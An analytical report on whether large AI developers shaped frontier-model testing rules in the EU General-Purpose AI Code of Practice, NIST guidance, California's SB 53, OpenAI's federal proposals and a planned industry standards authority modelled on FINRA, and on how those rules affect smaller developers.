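The exemption for similarly safe models may nevertheless favour incumbents. To use it, a developer must show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and that the developer has no other reason to expect more risk. It also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which developers are deemed to have of their own models. Google can therefore compare a new, cheaper Gemini model with an older one. A company releasing its first advanced model has no earlier model to use and cannot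 inspect a competitor's closed model, so it would have to find one with public parameters and unusually full documentation.

This condition has a good safety reason, since nobody can vouch for a comparison with a model they know little about. The exemption also does not help incumbents with their most capable models, which will usually score higher than their predecessors. The lobby paper contains no request for the condition, so incumbents may have gained this advantage without seeking it.

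Providers also failed to avoid outside testing after release. Another unsigned paper from the same register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access and suggested alternatives such as bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). The final chapter still requires free access for an adequate number of independent evaluators, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may set the criteria for selecting evaluators, but they cannot normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

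### The list of risks

The second draft had five compulsory risks. Four were early versions of those in the final text, and the fifth was large-scale illegal discrimination, such as the use of a biased model in many automated decisions about people. Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters to make the fifth risk optional, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they had used identical wording. The third draft made it optional.

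This is the best-documented success for incumbents in the safety chapter, but the sequence of events does not prove that the companies caused it. The drafters may have reached the same conclusion from the AI Act itself, which defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, because much weaker models can also discriminate. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that this reading is too narrow, because a recital of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. Political pressure is another possible explanation, since the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had promised in February 2025 that the Code would not create any extra burden.

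Whatever the cause, the change weakened the code by removing a mandatory assessment for every developer, large or small. The final chapter restored a little of that requirement by including non-discrimination, privacy and the environment among the examples that developers must draw on when they look for further risks.

Providers were less successful with harmful manipulation. *Key Considerations* recommended making it optional too, arguing that manipulation depends mostly on the product built around a model and that the AI Act already bans manipulative systems. The final chapter kept it as one of the four compulsory risks.

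### Elicitation and shared tools

For the most severe risks, the second draft called for developers to spend roughly as much effort on elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities) as on their leading research projects outside safety. A proposed indicator set the target at 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest such project, and at 33% for lower risks.

*Key opportunities for improvement* opposed fixed percentages of engineering hours, arguing that they would lock in current methods and discourage automation. A large provider or a group of them probably wrote the paper, since some of its phrases on copyright match those that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes from Google's and Microsoft's papers. LexisNexis (2025) reported that the third draft of the code dropped the performance indicators altogether.

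The objection has some merit, because hours are a poor measure of quality. But the target would have suited smaller developers, because it depended on the size of a company's own projects. A developer whose largest project occupied ten engineers would have needed far fewer hours than Google. The remaining requirement, to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely attackers, does not vary with a company's size. Removing the target weakened the requirements for everyone, but it probably saved the largest developers the most work.

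The final text also changed who decides what counts as good testing. In the second draft, an evaluation method was state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best. The final glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these advanced models accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. Providers therefore set the baseline that the state of the art must exceed. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' briefing *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the final Code also has less detail on what a safety framework should contain, and the Commission may be hoping for a market-led consensus. If so, the companies with the most testing experience will influence it most.

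The final chapter dropped the second draft's commitments to share evaluation tools and expertise, a change that received less attention but may have hurt smaller developers more. The second draft committed developers to make evaluation tools available to others where appropriate, and to aim to share their expertise with small firms and newer providers. Its proposed targets for larger companies were to give guidance to ten other parties and to share three new tools, each with at least five other providers or evaluators. If they shared through an industry body, that body could not use strict membership rules to shut out competitors. The final chapter mentions the advantages of sharing methods and infrastructure only in its introductory recitals.

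Removing the commitment leaves incumbents with less to do and their rivals with less help, which comes closer to entrenchment than anything else in the drafting history. However, neither of the two lobby papers proposes removing it. The drafters may have cut it simply to shorten the text, or because sharing tests for dangerous capabilities has its own risks.

### Reporting and staffing

The two lobby papers also contain several smaller demands, which had mixed results.

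| What the lobby papers asked for | What the final chapter contains |
|---|---|
| No routine six-monthly assessments of a developer's safety framework | An assessment every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
| Updated model reports only after major changes in risk | Updates every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions, for example if their abilities have not changed |
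| No separate assessment of each new model four weeks after notifying the Commission | No such assessment, but the developer must have an approved safety framework by then |
| Compulsory reports only on confirmed serious incidents, not on near misses | Near misses as supporting data in reports on serious incidents |
| No prescribed qualifications for a developer's own testers | "Indicative" qualifications, with three years of relevant work as an alternative to a PhD |
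| No duty to assess how a model behaves inside products | Tests that match the expected use, and monitoring of the developer's own products |

The changes weakened the code's reporting requirements. They may help smaller developers most, because a report takes about as long to write for a model with few users as for one with many.

*Key Considerations* opposed a requirement for testers with PhDs, even though a company like Google could have met it easily and a startup would have found it difficult. The paper's explanation was that in large organisations many teams with different backgrounds design and run evaluations. This opposition does not fit the theory that large developers want rules only they can meet. The large providers seem to have wanted flexibility for themselves, which in this case would also have helped their smaller rivals.

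### Who signed

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere and Mistral signed the code, according to extracts from the Commission's list of signatories on the website AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show some other way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta still refused to sign when the final text appeared.

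A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act and, as Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out, prove that its own methods are equally effective. As with harmonised standards, this is easier for a company like Meta than for a smaller developer, so smaller developers have a stronger reason to accept the Code even if they dislike some of the tests.

Signing is easier for small companies whose models are not advanced enough to fall under the safety chapter, because they do not have to run its tests, so their signatures are little evidence of whether the tests are affordable. Mistral's views are more relevant, since it trains large models with far less money than Google. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in early 2025 that Europe's main problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute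 noted in March 2025 that the only European provider affected by the systemic-risk rules had called the AI Act workable. Both remarks are about regulation in general and predate the final chapter, so they are weak evidence that the required tests suit a company of Mistral's size.

### Enforcement and revision

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls. The Code's wording matters more as a result, because a developer that falls short of "state-of-the-art" testing risks a dispute with a regulator that has these powers.

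The Commission can also give the Code formal force across the EU through an implementing act. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that it could do so without the companies' signatures, even if the text were stricter. This would weaken the companies' threat not to sign.

When the chairs and vice-chairs published the safety chapter, they recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review in mid-2027. They wanted independent experts and other stakeholders to contribute, but thought the process could be less thorough than the original nine months of drafting. A shorter process would be cheaper for a small company to follow, but would leave less time to organise a response to the incumbents' proposals.

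The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Its discussions could influence what counts as an adequate test well before any review of the Code. Because the glossary ties best practice to what providers accept, the expected level of testing can also rise or fall without any change to the text.

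## How a large developer's own tests become the expected tests

The Code ties best practice to what leading providers accept, so a testing method can become the expected one without any official choosing it. The method usually starts in a large developer's safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum then presents its members' shared methods as good practice, and officials consult its reports when they write guidance. Finally, a law or code refers to "best practice" or the "state of the art", and a regulator deciding what the phrase means will probably look at what the leading companies do.

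The threshold for biological risk has gone most of the way from being a large developer's own standard to being an expected one. Such a threshold sets how much a model would have to help an attacker before its developer must test further or add safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 is a recent example.

### From company policy to public promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for stricter safeguards on models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. OpenAI followed in December with a draft Preparedness Framework. It rated a model "high" risk if, for example, the model could enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threat.

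Some of these ideas came from outside the companies. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea of tying safeguards to tested capabilities, and Anthropic thanked it for its expertise when the first policy came out. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued in June 2023 that language models could make biological misuse possible for more people. The examples of dangerous abilities in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons.

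The same order also set a compute threshold, which required reports from developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A small company with a modest training run would spend less under a compute threshold, because it can check that threshold with arithmetic, while a capability threshold requires tests. However, a capability threshold is fairer to a company whose model took a lot of computing power but has no dangerous abilities.

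In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. Signatories could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, safeguards or deployment setting, or by risk estimates. Mistral and Cohere, which are much smaller than Google, could therefore keep the promise without adopting another company's definition. But the two governments had endorsed the basic format, in which each company writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds.

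### How six thresholds became a consensus

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. By the end of July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and five comments to the US government. According to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, one of its working groups aims to develop common approaches to biological thresholds.

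The Frontier Model Forum's main publication on this subject, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025), compares the six member companies' frameworks and finds that they use slight variations on one threshold. The threshold is whether a model, compared with other available resources, can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The Forum called this an emerging consensus among frontier AI companies and the wider biosafety community.

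| Developer | Whom the model would have to help | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An attacker with few resources | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Public research and tools available now |
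| Microsoft | Low-skilled attackers, at the highest risk level | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI | People with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

The choice of baseline could matter a great deal to a smaller developer. Suppose it releases a model in 2026 that is about as good at biology as one the public has used for a year. Compared with the tools of 2021, the new model helps an attacker considerably and may cross the threshold, but it adds almost nothing to what is already available in 2026. The Forum explained that a fixed baseline year keeps the standard from slipping as public tools improve but may be too inflexible in the long term, and it left the question open.

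The brief also discusses alternatives to capability thresholds. A risk threshold would put a number on the unacceptable probability or severity of harm, which is what people care about but is very hard to estimate. An outcome-based threshold is based on how much the model contributes to a specific threat scenario. The Forum preferred capability thresholds because they are a better proxy for risk than compute thresholds and easier to measure than risk thresholds. These reasons are sensible and do not depend on a company's size.

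The brief is weaker in its coverage of developers. Academics and government officials joined the Forum's expert discussions, but the brief compares only the members' frameworks, although Magic and Naver had published theirs by then. It therefore documents agreement among six of the world's richest developers. The Forum did not check whether smaller developers agreed, though they may largely have done so.

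Almost all the expense of adopting such a threshold comes from gathering evidence that a model stays below it. According to the Forum, a single test is unlikely to settle the matter, so developers should combine several. It listed abilities that would be strong warning signs, such as helping to acquire materials, troubleshooting laboratory protocols or carrying out biological research independently, and recommended uplift studies for some of them. But it wrote that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough, and that companies must use their own judgement about what "significant" help means.

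This vagueness could help or hurt a smaller developer. The developer can argue that a few cheap tests are sufficient, and if its model is behind the frontier, it can cite the Forum's acceptance of relative assessments. But a regulator who is unsure whether the evidence is sufficient may compare it with what Anthropic or OpenAI submitted.

### What the Forum asked of NIST

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI at the US standards agency NIST, published draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The draft already told developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with the alternatives. In *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800-1* (2024), the Frontier Model Forum asked the institute to clarify whether it meant a "marginal risk" approach, which counts only the danger that a model adds to what already exists. The second draft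 included marginal risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on updated guidelines* (2025).

The Forum appears to have got the change it wanted and may have influenced the wording, but NIST had already partly made that change, and others were discussing it too. Another federal agency had earlier defined marginal risk in a report on open-weight models, as the Forum itself pointed out. The AI Alliance, a separate group that supports open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations on the same draft. The change probably helps smaller developers too, because a model that trails the frontier usually adds little marginal risk.

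The Frontier Model Forum made its second major request, a more ambitious one, in September 2025. NIST was then preparing a "zero draft" on AI testing, a text that it writes with outside input and then offers to a standards organisation. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommended an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. The Forum proposed that NIST draw on the Forum's own technical reports, highlighting those on capability assessments and third-party assessments. It also wanted the draft to go to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international AI standards committee.

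If NIST and the committee agreed, methods that six companies had described as their own practice would become part of an international standard. Europe could then adopt the standard in full. A smaller developer could object along the way, but each objection would have to be made in a different forum and would take staff time.

The Forum recommended clear protocols for involving experts in testing and, for biological risks, consultation with life scientists who have advanced degrees and hands-on laboratory experience. The *Key Considerations* paper opposes prescribed qualifications for a company's own testers, but the two positions are compatible because a company can consult outside specialists without employing them. Finding and paying these specialists could be expensive for a smaller developer, while the Forum's members already work with them.

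There is little sign so far that NIST has followed the Forum's plan. Anyone could comment on the outline, and The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 American organisations, did so on the same day in its *Leadership Conference Letter to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025). The testing draft was still an outline in August 2026, and NIST expects standards organisations to change its zero drafts after receiving them.

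Meanwhile, the agency has published a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to build evaluations for their own purposes instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A smaller developer could use such a method to justify a test that differs from Google's.

### "Best practice" in the Code and in California

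The Code adopted the form of the companies' thresholds but none of their definitions. Under the Code, developers must define risk tiers by a model's capabilities and may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. They must set these tiers for CBRN weapons and the other three compulsory risks, so a developer that preferred a threshold based only on compute would have to change its method. But each developer can decide how much help to an attacker is too much.

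The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is stricter about the quality of the tests. Appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A smaller developer whose model plainly lacks biological knowledge could use this exception to rely on a simple question set. The exception is less useful for a model near the frontier, where risk is harder to rule out conclusively. Even Anthropic, with all its experts, could not say with full confidence which side of a threshold its model fell on.

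California's law refers to industry practice more directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer must then comply with that framework.

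The legislature did not define "industry-consensus best practices" or say who counts as the industry. A Forum brief that announces an emerging industry consensus on biological thresholds is an obvious candidate for such a practice. The legislators were certainly thinking of the large companies. They wrote in the law's findings that the major developers had already made frontier frameworks an industry best practice, and that not all developers reported enough. A California State Senate press release likewise cited the safety commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

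The clause is legally weak. It requires a developer to describe its approach to best practices but doesn't stop it from saying that it rejects one of them and why. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, says that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures. The law also encourages but does not require developers to match industry best practice in the reports they publish with each new model. A company that prefers an automated biology test to a trial with human experts can therefore say so in its framework and use that test.

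CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the official summaries of the bill's successive versions. An earlier version required a large developer to describe "in specific detail" the testing procedures it uses to assess catastrophic risks. The final version instead requires a description of how the developer approaches each subject, and its summary mentions industry consensus where the earlier one mentioned testing procedures. The legislature also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

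These and other changes weakened the bill, and the Assembly committee's analysis attributes them to opponents' concerns. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three others, including TechNet, opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. The analysis is unusually direct evidence that industry pressure changed the bill's text, although it does not match each change to the group that wanted it.

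One of the concessions was an exemption based on the same idea as marginal risk. The law does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The exemption helps smaller developers less than it might, because they have to find the information in a source such as a textbook or website and cannot cite a competitor's chatbot.

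The pressure to copy the large companies may come from customers, investors and acquirers rather than from the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. It predicts that risk assessments and transparency reports will become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, so startups may adopt them voluntarily. A startup that the law does not cover might then still need a biological threshold to satisfy an investor, who would care less than a court whether another method was legally acceptable.

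People who want stricter laws also look to company practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should have the power to set and enforce formal standards, which could identify best practices that have emerged from industry commitments. A public body would then set the standards, but much of their content would still come from company practice, and a developer would have less freedom to choose another method than it has in California.

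### OpenAI's plan for state and federal law

In 2026 OpenAI set out a plan, which it calls "reverse federalism", to turn these state laws into a national standard. In July Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, urged states to pass laws that mirror one another, which would create that standard in practice before Congress acts (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane 2026). He said these laws should have three main elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. California had supplied the first part, New York had shown that another state could adopt it, and Illinois had added the audits.

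OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on 2 June 2026, describes a federal stage in which Congress would build on the three state laws and then bar states from regulating the same frontier risks. CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also certify private assessors and work with frontier developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

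Uniform state laws help smaller developers because a company with two lawyers can deal with one set of rules more easily than with fifty. Lehane made this argument on behalf of startups. But the plan also spreads a format in which the basic document is a framework written by the company itself. If Congress adopted that format and overrode state law, a state might no longer be able to require a different approach, such as a free public test for small companies.

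In September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the rules should apply to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems, not to startups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. Lehane also warned against entrenching incumbents. Meanwhile, OpenAI would work with other frontier laboratories on voluntary industry standards.

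The most thorough criticism of the blueprint came from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan accepted that narrow rules burden small firms less than rules for everyone, but argued that the audits and pre-release evaluations would work as a "tollbooth" when a startup tries to enter the frontier tier. Whether that protects or harms competition depends on where the threshold lies and who pays, which the blueprint doesn't settle.

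Lehane's later promise to exempt startups does not fully answer this objection. Startups far from the frontier pose little threat to OpenAI, and one that was about to catch up would lose the exemption just as it began to compete. But a company that can afford to train a model near the frontier may well be able to afford the tests, so the strength of the objection depends on how much they cost.

Khan's second objection is to the tests themselves. The blueprint requires evaluations for loss of control and recursive self-improvement, for which no accepted methods exist, and it does not define "severe risk." CAISI would have to develop the methods with the companies it measures, using data they supply. Khan concluded that a neutral law would in effect be an industry regime if industry wrote its benchmarks. Choosing the measurements would thus give industry more lasting influence than shaping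 the text of the law.

This is a good argument about the future, although it gives too little weight to the other participants the blueprint names. As remedies, Khan proposed that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text. Published methods would be especially useful to a smaller developer, which could run the tests itself before submitting a model. Khan also questioned the need for an industry of certified private assessors. With only about five frontier developers, the government could test the models itself, perhaps faster and with more independence.

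The blueprint would also have federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. If CAISI fell behind schedule, a new developer could release its model but could not sell it to the government. An incumbent waiting for an evaluation could keep selling its previous model, which CAISI would already have evaluated.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* was harsher. It argued that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, so a large company could easily meet the new minimum, while a smaller one would have to build a department to do so. The article describes how the rules could entrench large companies, but it gives no cost figures and does not discuss the exemption for small developers.

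OpenAI does not always get the policy it wants, either. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted a civilian agency to evaluate frontier models, but the White House had just put the National Security Agency in charge.

### Influence or shared expertise

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology favour established companies, because these companies gain a lot from shaping the rules while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. By this reasoning, incumbents would benefit from almost any of these testing rules. That is a reason to look for their influence in the rules, but it cannot show which clauses resulted from it.

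Similar wording is often poor evidence of a developer's influence, because people who study the same danger read the same papers and use the same terms. The Code describes the CBRN risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. This resembles the Frontier Model Forum's consensus threshold, but it resembles Biden's executive order even more, and biosecurity researchers had expressed the same worry before any company published a framework. Several of the tests also originated outside the large developers. The common biology benchmarks that the Forum lists include LAB-Bench, from the non-profit FutureHouse, and WMDP, which the Center for AI Safety developed with academics and the company Scale AI.

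Arbitrary details are better evidence than general ideas that a rule was copied from a company. Any competent expert might propose measuring how much a model helps novices, but hardly anyone would independently choose the tools of 2021 as the baseline. If a law used that year, it probably came from OpenAI's framework. Neither the Code nor SB 53 contains such a detail from a company's biological threshold, which suggests that their drafters adopted a general approach rather than one company's procedure.

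A text's drafting history can also help show whether a company influenced it. The case for influence is strong if a clause changes after a company requests the change, other participants wanted the opposite, and officials give no separate reason. The narrowing of SB 53 comes close to meeting these conditions, since the legislature's own staff connected it to the opponents' concerns. The addition of marginal risk to NIST's guidelines does not, because the first draft already contained most of the idea.

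Even if a large developer's influence on testing standards is proven, it harms smaller developers only if it rules out cheaper ways to comply. So far the Code, SB 53 and NIST's guidance all leave the choice of test largely to the developer. Independent audits could narrow that choice. Under OpenAI's blueprint, an auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, which leaves a smaller developer free to write a simpler one. But OpenAI also calls for common audit standards. If those standards define an adequate biological test, an auditor could fail a company that had followed its own framework.

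## The plan of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for their own standards body

In September 2026 news outlets reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could set the common audit standards that OpenAI has called for. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. The companies would need to persuade only each other in this body, whereas they had to persuade drafters and legislators to influence the European Code or the Californian law.

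### From a federal plan to a private one

The companies first wanted a body with federal backing. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has studied AI governance, proposed a body modelled on FINRA in April 2026. His *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Google published a policy paper adopting the FINRA structure in June. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan on 14 July, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. He wanted a board of independent technical experts, federal oversight and industry funding. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyberattacks and biological threats. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

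The Trump administration considered something similar. Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, wrote that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. But *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li, of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, added that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed the order. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Hadas Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg also advised President Trump against an industry body.

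Only some details of the plan are on the record. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* relied on unnamed people for the body's tentative name, its lack of government oversight, its planned launch by early 2027 and nearly all the details of its work. An earlier article, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, also cited unnamed sources and reported that the talks had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

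As of early December 2026, no launch, charter or list of members had become public.

### Tests, members, money and sanctions

Li gives the fullest account of what the authority would do. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI, the US government's testing unit, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

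The power to accredit auditors may matter most to smaller developers. In the federal plan that OpenAI published in June, CAISI would have certified private auditors. Under the September plan, a body founded by three of the companies they audit would do so instead. An auditor who needs that body's approval has a reason not to annoy its founders. Accredited auditors might also be used to the founders' evaluation pipelines, in which case a smaller developer with a cheaper method would have to convince an auditor who had never seen it work.

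The authority would write the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation, but its membership is undecided. The planners do not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Being left out would save those developers money in the short run. But a company that crossed the threshold two years after the launch would face tests that its competitors had written without it. According to Li, some people in the industry fear this, especially for open-source developers. Thomas expects the same effect from a voluntary body that precedes a supervised one, because early participants would set norms that would probably survive official recognition. He presents this as an incentive to join.

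Nobody has published a fee schedule. Hassabis wrote that funding for the federal version would have to be substantial and come mostly from industry, to pay for technical talent and computing power. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of fifty would cost about $50 million a year, excluding computing power. If ten members split that equally, each would owe $5 million, which is negligible for Google but might force a smaller developer to give up a training run. Fees in proportion to revenue would solve this problem but leave the authority dependent on its largest payers. Thomas suggests a levy on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to all their customers. A smaller developer would then pay roughly according to how much computing power it used, and no single laboratory could threaten to withhold its share.

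The authority's sanctions are also unknown. Without legal backing, it could presumably expel a member, refuse a certificate or announce that a model had failed, but none of these would stop a release. They would hurt a company only if others relied on the authority's judgement, for example an insurer, a large customer or a court deciding what California's "industry-consensus best practices" are. A developer that had never joined could then suffer too.

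### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for brokers, inspects them, investigates possible violations, and can discipline or expel a firm, as the Cato Institute describes. The SEC supervises FINRA, reviews its rules, and can add to or delete from them. Thomas explains that the rules bind members with the force of law, and that a firm can appeal a decision to the SEC and then to a federal court. Because membership is compulsory, a large broker cannot avoid a rule it dislikes by leaving FINRA.

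FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors, who have no material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 from the industry. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. Each firm votes only for candidates in its own size class (FINRA notice, June 2026). The largest brokers therefore cannot choose the small firms' governors, which gives small firms more protection than startups have at JTC 21, the European standards committee.

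FINRA reserves three board seats for small brokers, but this does not show that its rules have been good for them. Three governors can easily be outvoted, and a rule that applies to every broker may still cost a ten-person firm more per client than a large bank. Judging the rules' effect on small firms would require data on their compliance costs, or on how many closed because of those costs.

There is better evidence that some members can gain too much influence. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market adequately. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares, had exercised undue influence over the association's regulatory work. The SEC's order required substantial public and non-industry representation in the association's governance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA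 Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Federal supervision had not prevented the problem, but it allowed the SEC to investigate and impose a remedy. A private AI authority would have no such supervisor.

On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to undo part of that remedy by letting industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. It argues that the conflicts behind the 1996 order ended when the association gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that the change would bring firms of more sizes and business models onto the board. If the SEC agrees, a standards body that copies FINRA will have an industry majority on its board.

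| Feature | FINRA | The AI authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The SEC reviews the rules and can change them | None |
| Membership | Compulsory | Undecided |
| Seats for small firms | Three, elected by small firms | None reported |
| Public governors | A majority, though FINRA wants to end this | No rule reported |
| Funding | Industry | No fee scale published |
| Sanctions | Discipline, up to expulsion from the industry | Not set out |

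The planners may still add some of these features. Their candidates for the top posts include people from outside the laboratories, such as former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. They had not yet approached all the candidates. Well-known leaders can give an organisation some independence, but a guaranteed vote would help a smaller developer more.

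Thomas proposes such rules for a supervised body. Developers would elect the industry governors, so that no company owned a seat, and there would be two or three more independent governors than industry ones. The government would decide which developers had to join, because incumbents would have an interest in drawing that line in their own favor. Thomas thinks startups developing new models at the frontier should be members, and that taking part would cost them little compared with what they spend on computing. This is plausible for a startup that can afford a frontier training run. However, most of the scheme needs an act of Congress, because private rules cannot bind a whole industry without government approval.

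Meanwhile, the Long-Term Stock Exchange is using the supervised route. It filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC on 1 December 2026, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. Exchanges have to submit their rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment, so a smaller developer could object before the standards took effect.

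### When rivals agree to hold back a product

A private authority would also have a legal problem if its members promised one another not to release any model that failed a test, such as one for whether a model can help make a biological weapon. They would be agreeing to limit what they sell, and customers who would have bought the better model would have to wait for it. If the authority only published the test and each member decided for itself what to do with the result, this would resemble ordinary standard-setting, which American antitrust law generally allows.

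Courts judge many joint projects by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Public safety does not automatically count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy engineering. The companies could defend a release agreement more easily if it were narrow and rested on a specific test result, but they could not be sure of winning.

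An antitrust lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, which may harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of such suits may also deter laboratories from joint safety testing, even when the testing is demonstrably beneficial. An article in Just Security explains that in-house lawyers cannot simply let researchers contact their counterparts at another company, because the legal analysis depends heavily on the facts of each case. The article adds that the barrier may be higher for startups, which can spare less money and time for legal reviews. A clear rule about sharing test results could therefore help smaller developers more than large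 ones.

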